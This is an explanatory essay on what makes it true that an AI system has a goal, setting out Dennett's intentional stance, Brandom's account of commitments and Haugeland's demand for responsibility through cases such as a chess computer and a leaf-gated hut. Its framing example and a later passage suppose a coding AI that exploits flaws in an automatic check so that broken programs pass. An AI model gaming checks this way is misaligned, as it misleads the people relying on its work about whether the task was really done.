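# What makes it true that an AI system has a goal: the intentional stance and normative status accounts

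## The question and the three answers

An engineer might naturally say "It wants to pass the test" about an AI system that keeps rewriting a program until an automatic check accepts it. The sentence attributes a goal to the system, and philosophers disagree about what would make it true. It might be true because of how the system behaves, something inside it, or what people are entitled to demand of it. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett, Robert Brandom and John Haugeland gave different answers, though they mostly had people, animals and much simpler machines in mind.

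AI safety researchers need a definition of goals because many of the harms they try to prevent would come from systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Without a definition, researchers cannot say what a test for such a goal should detect, or whether two tests with different results measure the same thing.

According to the essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, the vocabulary of belief and desire is already widespread in experiments on large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), but the field lacks a theory that would justify using it.

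### What a goal is about

Philosophers treat having a goal as one case of intentionality, which means being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a belief about icebergs, which is about something, whereas an iceberg is not. Desires have intentionality too. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, someone who wants a mosquito to buzz off has a desire directed at the mosquito and at the possibility of its leaving. A goal is about a state of affairs to be reached, such as a passed test. Intending, despite the similar name, is only one of the states of mind that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and hatreds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

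Aboutness differs from ordinary physical relations because it can hold even when one of the two things does not exist. Nobody can sit on a nonexistent chair, but a person can want a two-ton diamond, in Dennett and Haugeland's example, even if there has never been one. Goals are nearly always about outcomes that do not exist yet. While an AI system is still working to pass a test, it has not passed and may never pass, so having that goal cannot consist in an ordinary physical connection between the system and the outcome.

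The wording used to describe a goal also matters. Suppose a man hopes that Jones will marry his sister, and doesn't know that Jones is the Mad Strangler. It does not follow that he hopes the Mad Strangler will marry his sister. The engineer's sentence raises the same problem. As long as the automatic check has no flaws, it accepts exactly the programs that work, so a system that wants a working program will behave like one that wants an accepted program. The two will differ in behavior only when a flaw in the check lets a broken program through. An account of goals has to identify which of the two the system wanted all along, or explain why the question has no answer.

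The logician W. V. O. Quine thought this sensitivity to wording so damaging that science should do without talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett and Haugeland reply that the theories meant to replace such talk, which mention only behaviour or only physiology, have failed to predict much of the intelligent behaviour of people and animals. Proponents of these theories also end up using the words they meant to avoid, for instance when a behaviourist defines a stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus.

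### Three questions in one sentence

People who argue over whether an AI system "really wants" something are often asking different questions. One may be asking whether attributing the goal helps predict what the system will do. Another may be asking whether the system has the goal, regardless of whether attributing it is useful to anyone. Someone dealing with the consequences may be asking whether anybody can hold the system to the goal, as people hold each other to a promise or a plan.

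These questions can have different answers even in everyday life. "The river wants to reach the sea" predicts the river's course fairly well, but hardly anyone thinks the river has a goal. A prisoner may long to escape for twenty years and never try, so his desire is real but a poor guide to what he does. A man who has promised to return a book can be held to his promise even if he has no intention of keeping it. With AI systems, which question matters depends on who is asking. An engineer deciding whether to let the system edit its own test files mostly needs to predict what it will do. A customer who acted on what a system told her needs to know who is obliged to honour it, which she could not learn from even a perfect forecast of the system's behaviour.

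### Dennett: good prediction is enough

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. People take the intentional stance toward a system when they predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Dennett argues that a system has a goal if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and the most predictive interpretation includes that goal, and that nothing more is required. On this view, an engineer who shows that "it wants to pass the test" predicts an AI system's behaviour better than any rival description has also shown that the description is true.

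On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on how well it works to describe it as one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for AI safety researchers, therefore recommends that they stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and instead debate how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent, based on the available information.

Critics worry that this makes the goal depend on the observer. According to *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* (Slors, 2015), Dennett replies that the stance picks out patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone looks. Slors adds that many philosophers remain unconvinced because they still disagree about what a pattern is and in what sense it is real.

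### Brandom: a goal is a commitment

On Brandom's account, having a goal in the full sense means having undertaken a commitment, and commitments exist only in a community whose members attribute them to one another and keep track of who is committed to what. For "it wants to pass the test" to be literally true, the system would then have to take part in such a practice, even if its behavior were perfectly predictable.

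The account rests on the distinction between normative statuses and normative attitudes. A normative status settles what someone ought to do or may do. Suppose Ana borrows fifty dollars from Ben and promises to repay him on Friday. Ana now has the status of owing the money, and Ben has the status of being allowed to ask for it. Someone shows a normative attitude by treating a person, in practice, as having a status. Ben shows one when he reminds Ana on Friday, complains on Saturday and refuses to lend to her again.

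Either status or attitude can exist without the other. If Ben forgets the loan, Ana still owes him fifty dollars. If he mistakes Ana's sister for Ana and demands the money from her, the sister owes him nothing. Brandom nevertheless explains statuses in terms of attitudes. On his account, there would be no debts if nobody had ever treated anybody as owing anything. This makes it hard for him to explain how attitudes can create a status and still be mistaken about it.

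The debt also shows why Brandom does not rest his case on prediction. Ana may be so unreliable about repaying debts that the best prediction is that she will keep the money, but she still owes it.

### Haugeland: the thinker must answer for the standards

Haugeland agrees with Brandom that thinking depends on socially shared standards, but doubts that sharing them is enough. He holds that a thinker must also take responsibility for the standards, which means insisting that things meet them and being prepared to revise or abandon them if things persistently do not.

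Haugeland asked for so much because an account of thought has to leave room for a whole community to be wrong about the world. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, an essay on his book *Having Thought*, attempts to explain thought in scientific terms have run into trouble over collective misidentification, and the idea of an objective world is in danger if such error is impossible. Eighteenth-century chemists widely agreed that burning materials give off phlogiston, which does not exist. If correctness were whatever the community accepts, those chemists could not have been mistaken. For their agreement to count as a mistake, somebody had to care more about getting combustion right than about agreeing with colleagues.

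Haugeland's account sets a high bar for the engineer's sentence. To want to pass the test in his sense, a system would have to treat a false pass as its own failure, even when nobody would penalise it.

### Borrowed meaning

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction between two ways of having meaning. The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon only because it has a role in a language that people with beliefs about Napoleon use to communicate. It has derivative intentionality, which is meaning that comes from those who make, use or interpret a thing. A reader who understands the sentence thinks of Napoleon, and her thought does not seem to need another reader to make it about him. Philosophers who accept this appearance say she has original intentionality, which is meaning that something has in its own right.

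A machine's goals seem to be borrowed from people, as the meaning of ink on a page is. Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia whose owners load its contents into a computer and turn its index into a question-answering program. Naive users might think they were communicating with another person. But on this reasoning, the program is still a tool, and its only goal, answering questions correctly, is borrowed. The passage was written in 1987 but could be used almost unchanged to dismiss modern chatbots. Dennett and Haugeland call the reasoning persuasive but say it is not really an argument. It describes how the case strikes people and gives no test for telling a borrowed goal from one that a system has in its own right.

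Dennett goes further and rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality. His example is a shopper who writes out a list one day and remembers what to buy on another. Everyone agrees that the marks on the paper have derived intentionality. Dennett holds that whatever stores the items in the shopper's brain has the same status. If he is right, a machine's goals can't be dismissed for being derived, because human goals are derived too. If he is wrong, the engineer's sentence might predict the machine's behavior perfectly and still be true only in a derived sense, as when we say that a map "knows" the way to Paris.

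### Haugeland's map of 1990

In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), Haugeland sorted the existing theories of intentionality by placing their defenders on a baseball field. Each base stands for a different idea of where intentionality comes from. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* (Veit 2022) reviews his survey in detail.

Haugeland put the neo-Cartesians on first base, among them Jerry Fodor, Hartry Field and Zenon Pylyshyn, who locate original intentionality inside the mind. On their view, internal symbols have meaning because of how they interact in a working system, much as in a computer, and words and traffic signs get their meaning from these symbols. To find out whether the AI system has a goal, a neo-Cartesian would look inside it for a state that represents the passed test. Neo-Cartesians have had difficulty explaining how a physical state comes to represent anything. Their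 early confidence that an explanation was near has faded, and by 2015 Fodor and Pylyshyn were comparing meaning to the Loch Ness Monster.

The second answer is neo-behaviourism, held by Dennett, Quine and Robert Stalnaker. Neo-behaviourists distrust definite inner states and ask when it is useful to describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Haugeland objected that a mousetrap can be described this way. One can ascribe to it the desire to kill a mouse and the beliefs that a mouse is within reach and that snapping will kill it. The ascription predicts the snap but still seems mistaken. The example does not refute Dennett, who denies that any principled line separates literal ascriptions from metaphorical ones, but it shows what one has to accept to hold his view.

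The neo-pragmatists, on third base, hold that original intentionality is a social institution that a community maintains by making its members conform. They include Brandom, Martin Heidegger, Wilfrid Sellars and Haugeland himself, who later added a demand for responsibility. Their problem is the opposite of the one raised by the mousetrap, because their view excludes too much. Haugeland acknowledged that it rules out animals, robots without a society and human beings who grow up in isolation, yet most people would say that a hungry dog wants its dinner. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, also press the worry that the view is circular, since taking part in a social practice requires intelligence, and intelligence seems to require intentionality already.

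Haugeland's place on the field seems inconsistent with the 1987 article, which lists him with Dennett among those who doubt original intentionality. Veit provides a distinction that makes sense of this. Haugeland used "original" to mean only "not derivative", and left open where such intentionality comes from. John Searle, a neo-Cartesian, used "intrinsic" for a much stronger claim, that brain states have meaning because of the physics and chemistry of the brain. A philosopher can reject Searle's claim and still believe that some meaning is original, such as the meaning sustained by a community's practices.

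In a later proposal, Hutto and Satne argue that each base fails alone and that the three should work together. They separate a simple directedness, which natural selection can explain, from the richer intentionality of beliefs that can be true or false, which social practices supply. Slors illustrates the simple kind with a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly. The frog is aiming at something but has no concept of food to classify it under. Another later proposal, from Veit, gives up on content altogether, for both thoughts and sentences, and treats talk of beliefs and desires as a useful fiction. "It wants to pass the test" would then be false of the AI system, and equally false of a student sitting an exam. Veit reports that Dennett compared this sort of argument to a notorious proof that bees cannot fly. Someone who accepts Veit's conclusion would still have to explain why the fiction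 predicts so well, and would still have obligations, such as a debt due on Friday.

Eight cases follow. Four come from the philosophers, and each isolates one idea. A chess computer shows how much prediction can achieve, and a hut that people may enter only with a leaf shows how a community creates commitments. A coin machine moved to Panama tests the idea of borrowed meaning, and a chess player who will not accept an illegal move illustrates responsibility. The other four come from AI. Two of them, a mouse looking for cheese and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, concern what researchers can learn about a system's goals from its behaviour. The last two, a language model whose user asks it to stand by its answer and an airline chatbot that promised a refund, concern who answers for what a machine says.

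## A chess computer that wants to win: Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett first explained the intentional stance with a chess-playing computer. Suppose a woman playing against the computer leaves her knight as bait where the computer can take it. If it does, it will lose a rook a few moves later. She wants to know whether the computer will take the knight, and *Intentional Systems* describes three ways to predict its move.

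### One move, three predictions

She could take the physical stance and predict what the machine will do from its physical make-up. She would need to know the state of every component and the relevant laws of nature, and then trace the energy of her typed move through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance when something has gone wrong, because neither of the other stances can predict a breakdown. For instance, they can use it to predict that the machine won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

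From the design stance, she would ignore the hardware and assume that the machine will execute its program correctly. She would need a copy of the program and would have to follow its instructions by hand. She could do this at the level of transistors and switches, or at the level of larger parts that generate strategies and test their consequences. Her prediction would fail if a component burned out. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

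The intentional stance requires much less, and no knowledge of electronics. She needs only the rules, the position on the board and an assumption about the machine's goals, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defending its own. Within a minute, she can ask what the best move would be, see that taking the knight would lose the machine a rook, and predict that it will leave the knight alone.

To predict the move this way, she has to assume that the design is good, as well as that the machine is working as designed. If the program looks only two moves ahead, it will take the knight, and her prediction will be wrong even though nothing has broken. Her prediction may also fail because several moves are equally good, or because she plays worse than the machine and misses its best move. That last problem has grown since 1971. Chess programs now beat every human player, so a person can be much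 more confident that the program will win than that it will make any particular move.

A person can switch between stances without contradiction. In Dennett's examples, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, its redesigner takes the design stance, and its repairman takes the physical stance. But successful prediction from one stance may reveal little about how the machine would be described from another. Someone who assumes the computer wants to win can predict that it will refuse the knight, whatever program it is running, so a correct prediction does not support any particular theory of how the program works. Dennett says that a theorist who explains behaviour by inner messages or commands has taken out a loan of intelligence, since something has to understand them. The theorist repays the loan by describing a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything.

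### The recipe

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer made its behaviour predictable, not that it really had them. He didn't mind if people preferred to call them "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out this strategy as a procedure and made a much stronger claim about it.

The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The chess computer has received every move so far, so the predictor credits it with knowing where the pieces are. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as someone having typed in a move incorrectly.

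The predictor next works out which desires the system ought to have. For people, these include desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever they believe is the best means to those ends. The chess computer ought to have desires starting with checkmate, which gives it a reason to want to keep its rook. Finally, the predictor works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the system will do it. This often produces a short list of actions rather than a single one. Dennett says that most chess positions allow a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

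The word "ought" is there because behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from desires. If the machine refuses the knight, it may want to win and have seen the trap, or it may want to lose and believe that the knight is safe to take. The predictor prefers the first explanation because a machine with the whole position in memory ought to see the trap, and a machine built to play chess ought to want to win. *Intentional Systems* makes the same point about imaginary creatures on a distant planet. An observer could start ascribing beliefs and desires to them only by assuming that natural selection had designed them well for their needs.

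Dennett's stronger claim is that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer. On this view, the chess computer wants to win if the interpretation that best predicts its play includes winning among the computer's goals.

### 900 dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a mild kind of realism about beliefs. He had once come close to calling them useful fictions, and a goal that exists because it helps with predictions sounds like one too. In the paper, he compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, yet physicists have good reason to take it seriously. He contrasts this with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but of no use to anyone.

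To decide when a pattern is real, Dennett draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series of data is random if there is no shorter way to transmit it than to list every item. Dennett counts a pattern in the data as real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, even if no one has thought of it.

Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black squares. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten rows of ninety, alternating ten black and ten white" takes far fewer. If a share p of the dots, scattered at random, have the wrong colour, an exact description has to give the pattern and identify the errors.

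Dennett suggests listing the errors by number: dot 57, dot 88 and so on. That works well when there are few of them. But picking out one dot among 900 takes nearly 10 bits, so at 10% errors a list of 90 exceptions would take about 880 bits and save almost nothing. Information theory provides a better code. When errors are rare, the message "this dot is as expected" is hardly news and can be very short on average, while the rare message "this dot is wrong" can be longer. The average cost per dot is then the binary entropy:

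H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Describing the errors in the whole picture takes about 900 × H(p) bits. The last column of the table adds 50 bits for describing the pattern itself, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Share of wrong dots | H(p), bits per dot | Cost of the errors | Total with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 73 bits | 123 bits |
| 10% | 0.469 | 422 bits | 472 bits |
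| 25% | 0.811 | 730 bits | 780 bits |
| 50% | 1.000 | 900 bits | 950 bits |

At 25% errors, the description is still shorter than the list of dots, so by Dennett's criterion the squares are really there. At 50%, it is longer and the pattern is gone, even if the program that made the picture started by drawing perfect squares. With a 50-bit description, the break-even point is about 36% errors. Ordinary image files behave similarly. Geometry Matters reproduces a figure by Tyler Millhouse showing six checkerboard images, each 65 KB before compression, whose compressed sizes range from 1 KB for the cleanest to 65 KB for the noisiest.

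These figures are for an exact copy, and people often want less. Someone may care only that the picture shows five squares with about a quarter of the dots wrong, not which ones. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that random data are very easy to compress when the aim is to reproduce their statistics, since tossing a coin is a perfectly good model of coin tossing.

The same arithmetic applies to chess, where a typical position has around thirty legal moves. Recording one move without any theory of the player takes about 4.9 bits. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves. If the machine always picks one of the remaining three, recording its move takes only 1.6 bits, which saves about 130 bits over a game of forty moves. Describing what makes a chess move good would take much more than that, so a single game would not justify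 saying that the machine wants to win. A thousand games would save about 130,000 bits, which could offset the length of a fairly detailed account of good chess.

Dennett uses the Game of Life to show that such patterns do not depend on ignorance of the physics. In this simulation, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell of a grid is on or off, and one rule determines its next state. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Applying the rule predicts the whole grid perfectly. Some groups of cells move across the grid and collide, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer out of them and program it to play chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells.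 An observer who knew that the pattern was playing chess could predict roughly what trillions of cells would do by looking for a good move, without applying the rule to any of them. Her prediction could fail if the program played badly or stray cells damaged the machine.

### Two interpreters, two sets of goals

The criterion allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a picture of plain squares in which a third of the dots don't fit the squares. Jones bets on the squares and expects to lose one bet in three. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5% of the time.

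Recording Jones's errors would take about 820 bits and Brown's about 260, so Brown has the shorter description unless his pattern is itself very long to state. But Jones's pattern is also much shorter than the list of dots, and it is easier to use, so he may place more bets and make just as much money as Brown. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much time the bettor has and how much an error costs.

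Brown knows more than Jones in this case, but in Dennett's harder case neither has the better account. Both interpret a woman called Ella, and their accounts of what she believes and wants mostly agree. Their predictions sometimes differ, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is right on some of these occasions, and neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account. If Ella does kill herself when Jones predicted she wouldn't, he can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he predicted she would order the lobster and she ordered the steak. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires.

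The philosopher Donald Davidson also thought that behaviour could support several interpretations, and he found this harmless. He compared two interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett replies that the comparison fails because Jones and Brown make different bets, whereas nobody could win money from a Celsius user by using Fahrenheit.

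So a system need not have a single true list of goals. Suppose an AI system that writes programs sometimes exploits a flaw in the automatic check and sometimes reports it. One engineer says it wants programs that work and occasionally slips, while another says it wants programs that pass the check and occasionally misses a chance to cheat. If further tests favour one account, there is a fact about which goal the system has. If both accounts keep predicting equally well, then on Dennett's view there is nothing left to discover about what the system "really" wants. An engineer who worries mainly about flawed checks may still have good reason to prefer whichever account better predicts what the system does when a check is flawed, since she can't dismiss those cases as noise.

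In *True Believers* Dennett wrote that the problem of rival interpretations both making sense is practically negligible for people, because they are so complex. He compared interpreting a person to deciphering a coded message, an analogy he borrowed from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer the message, the smaller the chance that two unrelated ways of deciphering it both make sense. Some interpretations are plainly wrong, and their defenders have to invent ever stranger beliefs to save them, for instance that Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for chocolates wrapped in foil.

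Jerry Fodor would settle such disputes by looking for the pattern inside the head, where he expected to find beliefs and desires written in a language of thought. Dennett thought some version of this might be correct, but he considered it a separate claim that needed its own evidence, because a tidy pattern in behaviour can come from an untidy process. To illustrate this, he started a second set of dot pictures with blurred bands and repeatedly recoloured small groups of dots to match the majority colour in each group. This produced sharp edges, although the recolouring rule did not specify any.

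### Thermostats, lecterns and metal snakes

If a thing has a goal whenever we can predict its behaviour by attributing one, many things seem to have goals. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern at which he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so the attribution correctly predicts what the lectern does.

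Dennett replies that interpreting the lectern as having beliefs and desires adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stand still, and he chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The chess player, however, had no other practical way to predict her opponent's move. The length criterion explains the difference, because "It stays where it is" already describes everything the lectern does, and adding desires only makes the description longer.

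The thermostat is a harder case, since it does respond to its surroundings. Dennett accepts that it has something like beliefs and desires, but of a very poor kind. The state that switches on the boiler could just as well control the water level in a tank if someone attached it to different equipment. He imagines adding to the device bit by bit: eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, the ability to choose and buy fuel. With each addition there are fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and its states are more definitely about the temperature of a room. He sees no magic moment at which real belief begins. (Whether an attachment can fix what a state is about is the subject of the coin machine case.)

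People who find this too generous can use a stricter test. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, an essay that broadly supports him, proposes a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, but "it wants food" brings it together. For a simple thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so by this test, saying that it wants something adds nothing.

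Peter beim Graben's *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2018) discusses a more tempting example. Physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snake-like chains, some of which swam about, picked up loose spheres and sped up as they grew. One of the physicists remarked that a chain seemed to "hunt", although the physics of the chains is well understood. According to beim Graben, success with the intentional stance is necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer, which also requires meeting conditions of stability.

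Dennett can explain why the snake seems a poor candidate for having a goal without adding conditions. Calling the snake hungry lets us predict that the chain will collect more spheres, but little else. Calling a dog hungry also lets us predict what it will do at a closed door, or when its owner picks up a lead. On this account, the snake differs from the dog only in degree, and anyone who is sure that metal beads want nothing at all will think Dennett concedes too much.

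### The boy at the lemonade stand

The intentional stance assumes rationality, but people often reason badly. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, written decades earlier) gives the example of a boy at his lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. Someone who insisted that the boy was rational would look for a belief or desire that made this reasonable, such as a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents or a desire to cheat. Most people would assume that he isn't good at sums yet.

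Attributing the wrong beliefs to someone matters more when we are deciding whether to blame them. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. The data on his desk implied an equation that any competent engineer would have taken as a warning, but the theorem needed to derive it from the data was not proved until six months later. A perfectly rational believer believes everything that follows from his beliefs, so a perfectly rational Oscar would have known of the danger. The real Oscar is excused because he did not know.

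Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The first is that describing behaviour in terms of beliefs stops working when rationality fails, and the predictor has to fall back on the design stance. Stich agrees that this happens with bizarre behaviour, but denies that it happens with ordinary slips in arithmetic. The second reply is to start from perfect rationality and then allow for particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Dennett was uneasy about this at first, and compared it to adding a rule to chess under which a game with a few illegal moves still counts as legal. Later he accepted that people rely on what they have learned about one another's weaknesses, but he insisted that this knowledge supplements a framework of rationality.

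Stich would drop Dennett's framework. He thinks people interpret others by comparing them with themselves, which explains why strange mistakes make someone harder to interpret and familiar ones don't.

Dennett's later work on patterns supports the second reply. If the boy always forgets to carry a digit, "he wants to give the right change but forgets to carry" is a shorter description of his behaviour than "he gives the right change" followed by a long list of exceptions. Likewise, "it wants to win but looks only two moves ahead" correctly predicts that a weak chess program will take the knight. We still attribute the goal, and we use the known weakness to help predict the move. This concedes something to Stich, because perfect rationality is now only a starting point. But Stich's own proposal works less well for machines. A chess program can make mistakes that no human player would make,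 and comparing it with ourselves would then be a poor guide to what it is trying to do.

### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of intelligent behaviour guarantees intelligence. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers writing down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores all of these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

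The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it. A similar machine could play chess from a table that gave a good move for every position. It would refuse the knight, and its opponent would do well to treat it as wanting to win. On Dennett's criterion it would want to win, although it never works out the consequences of any move.

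Such a machine would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

*True Believers* does not mention Block, but part of it can serve as an answer to him. Dennett says that as engineers try to build systems with more versatile behaviour, the internal complexity tends to grow explosively, and small additions can overwhelm the largest computers. Brains are finite and compact, so they must have some efficient way of representing the world. We can therefore learn something about a system's insides from a test that looks only at behaviour, since nothing in our world could pass it by storing every response in advance.

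Block had considered this reply and thought it missed the point. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible machine is enough to refute such a claim. Anyone who adds that the behaviour must come from a process that avoids explosive growth admits that the process matters as well as the behaviour, which is what Block set out to prove.

Block's machine is a counterexample to Dennett's claim only if the claim is meant as a full account of having a goal, rather than as a guide to systems that somebody could actually build. Even then, one could accept that the giant table wants to win. Stich also points out that Dennett admitted we would change our minds about some "people" if we found out that they were puppets controlled by Martians. The discovery need not make the puppets' behaviour any less predictable, so if it would still change our minds, we care about where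 behaviour comes from as well as how well we can predict it.

### Martians who don't need the stance

The last objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, also involves Martians. Suppose some Martians know physics so well that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They don't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If having goals means that the stance is useful, people would seem to have goals from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

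Dennett conceded that he had invited this reading. In 1971 he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. In *True Believers* he argues that anyone may decline to take the intentional stance toward a chess computer, but how well the stance would work is an objective fact.

He also argues that the Martians would miss what physically different actions can have in common. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not notice that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, with different movements or words, and had much the same effect on the market. A list of particle positions doesn't show that all of these are orders for 500 shares.

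In another of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car with two people and a bottle of wine will arrive within the hour. A Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating the route, the traffic and every near-collision. The listener's success will look like magic to the Martian if he does not know about beliefs and desires.

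The example supports Dennett's claim that the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. It does less to answer the worry about which pattern to choose, because he also holds that two interpreters with different interests can each be right to prefer a different one. This hardly matters for the chess computer, since every sensible interpretation of its play gives it the goal of winning, but it matters more when two interpretations agree on nearly everything a system does and differ on the one decision someone needs to predict.

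## A hut that may be entered only with a leaf: Brandom's account of commitments

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom imagines a community that has no language but does have a rule. Members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree. If someone tries to enter without one, the others beat him with sticks. The rule exists only in what the members do, and their behaviour makes the leaf a licence to enter.

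Brandom thinks a goal, in the full sense, binds whoever has it. The hut example shows how anything could come to bind anyone, in a case so simple that the people involved have no words yet for making promises or plans.

### Habits and norms

*Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls this first chapter one of the least satisfactory in the book. The essay describes a social norm as a rule that determines, implicitly or explicitly, whether an action is correct. Brandom wants norms that are implicit in practice because he thinks two simpler accounts fail.

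People must be able to follow some norms correctly without consulting a rule, because they can apply a rule wrongly. If a villager needed a rule to tell him which leaves count, he would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

The other account treats a norm as a regularity, such as the fact that people who enter the hut usually carry a leaf. This leaves no room for mistakes, because a villager who enters without a leaf weakens the regularity but does nothing wrong. Past behaviour also fits too many regularities. *Making Meaning* (Reinikainen 2024) discusses a famous version of this problem from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. People have added only finitely many numbers, and their sums fit both addition and an invented operation that gives the same results up to some limit nobody will ever reach, but different results beyond it. Similarly, every entry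 to the hut so far fits both "show a leaf" and "show a leaf until the year 3000".

Dennett could reply that "show a leaf" is the better pattern because it is the shorter description. That may be a good reason to predict that people will carry leaves after the year 3000, but it doesn't explain why it would then be wrong to enter without one.

### A beating and a missed festival

Brandom therefore looks at both how the villagers enter the hut and how they respond when others enter. A response that treats an act as correct or incorrect is a sanction, and he compares two kinds of sanction.

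The beating is an external sanction. An observer can describe it as sticks hitting a man's back, without mentioning what anyone ought to do or may do. Suppose instead that anyone who enters without a leaf may no longer attend the weekly festival. This is an internal sanction, because the punishment for breaking one norm is a change in what other norms allow. An observer can't fully describe it without words like "may". Reporting that a guard turns the offender away isn't enough, because a guard can also turn away people who are allowed to attend, and an offender who sneaks past the guard still isn't allowed to attend.

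An account of norms that relies on sanctions hasn't got rid of norms, because people can apply sanctions correctly or incorrectly. Suppose we try to define an incorrect act in purely behavioural terms, as one the community tends to beat people for. The villagers might beat a woman whose leaf they failed to see in the dark, while a thief slips into the hut unnoticed. If correctness depended on who gets hit, the woman would have entered incorrectly and the thief correctly. We could say instead that the thief deserved a beating and the woman didn't, but "deserved" is already a normative word.

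Internal sanctions, which change what a person may do, can form a chain. Someone who attends a festival he is barred from might lose his share of the harvest, and if he takes the share anyway, he might forfeit something else. The chain may end in a beating, but Brandom sees no reason why it must. In his phrase, it could be "norms all the way down". He still thinks that norms, like debts, depend on how people treat one another, but he denies that a description of behaviour without words like "correct" and "may" could mean the same as a statement of the norm.

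In *Implicit Norms*, Salis (2019) reports Anandi Hattiangadi's argument that Brandom avoids neither the regress of rules nor the reduction of norms to regular behaviour. If beatings sustain the norm about entering the hut, it may be no more than a regularity in who beats whom, and if other norms sustain it, a new regress seems to begin. Salis thinks that a correct understanding of sanctions helps to answer both charges. The new regress looks less harmful than the regress of rules. A villager who needed a further rule before he could apply any rule would never get into the hut, but villagers can treat a man as barred from the festival without first working out what sustains that norm. However, this explains only how such a practice keeps going, and it remains unclear how the first norm could have arisen among creatures that had none.

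### Keeping score

The villagers have norms but no beliefs or intentions in Brandom's sense, because nothing they do counts as giving a reason. To give reasons, they need to make claims. A claim can serve as a reason for other claims, and people can ask for reasons for it. *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom 2018), a set of lectures that restates the theory, describes making a claim as "exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". To understand a claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it.

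On this account, a speaker makes a commitment by doing something that entitles others to hold them to it, whatever the speaker is thinking. Brandom's example is the old British practice in which men enlisted by accepting a shilling from a recruiting officer. Some men took the coin while drunk in a tavern and found out the next day what they had done. They had still enlisted, because accepting the shilling entitled others to treat them as enlisted and to court-martial them if they left.

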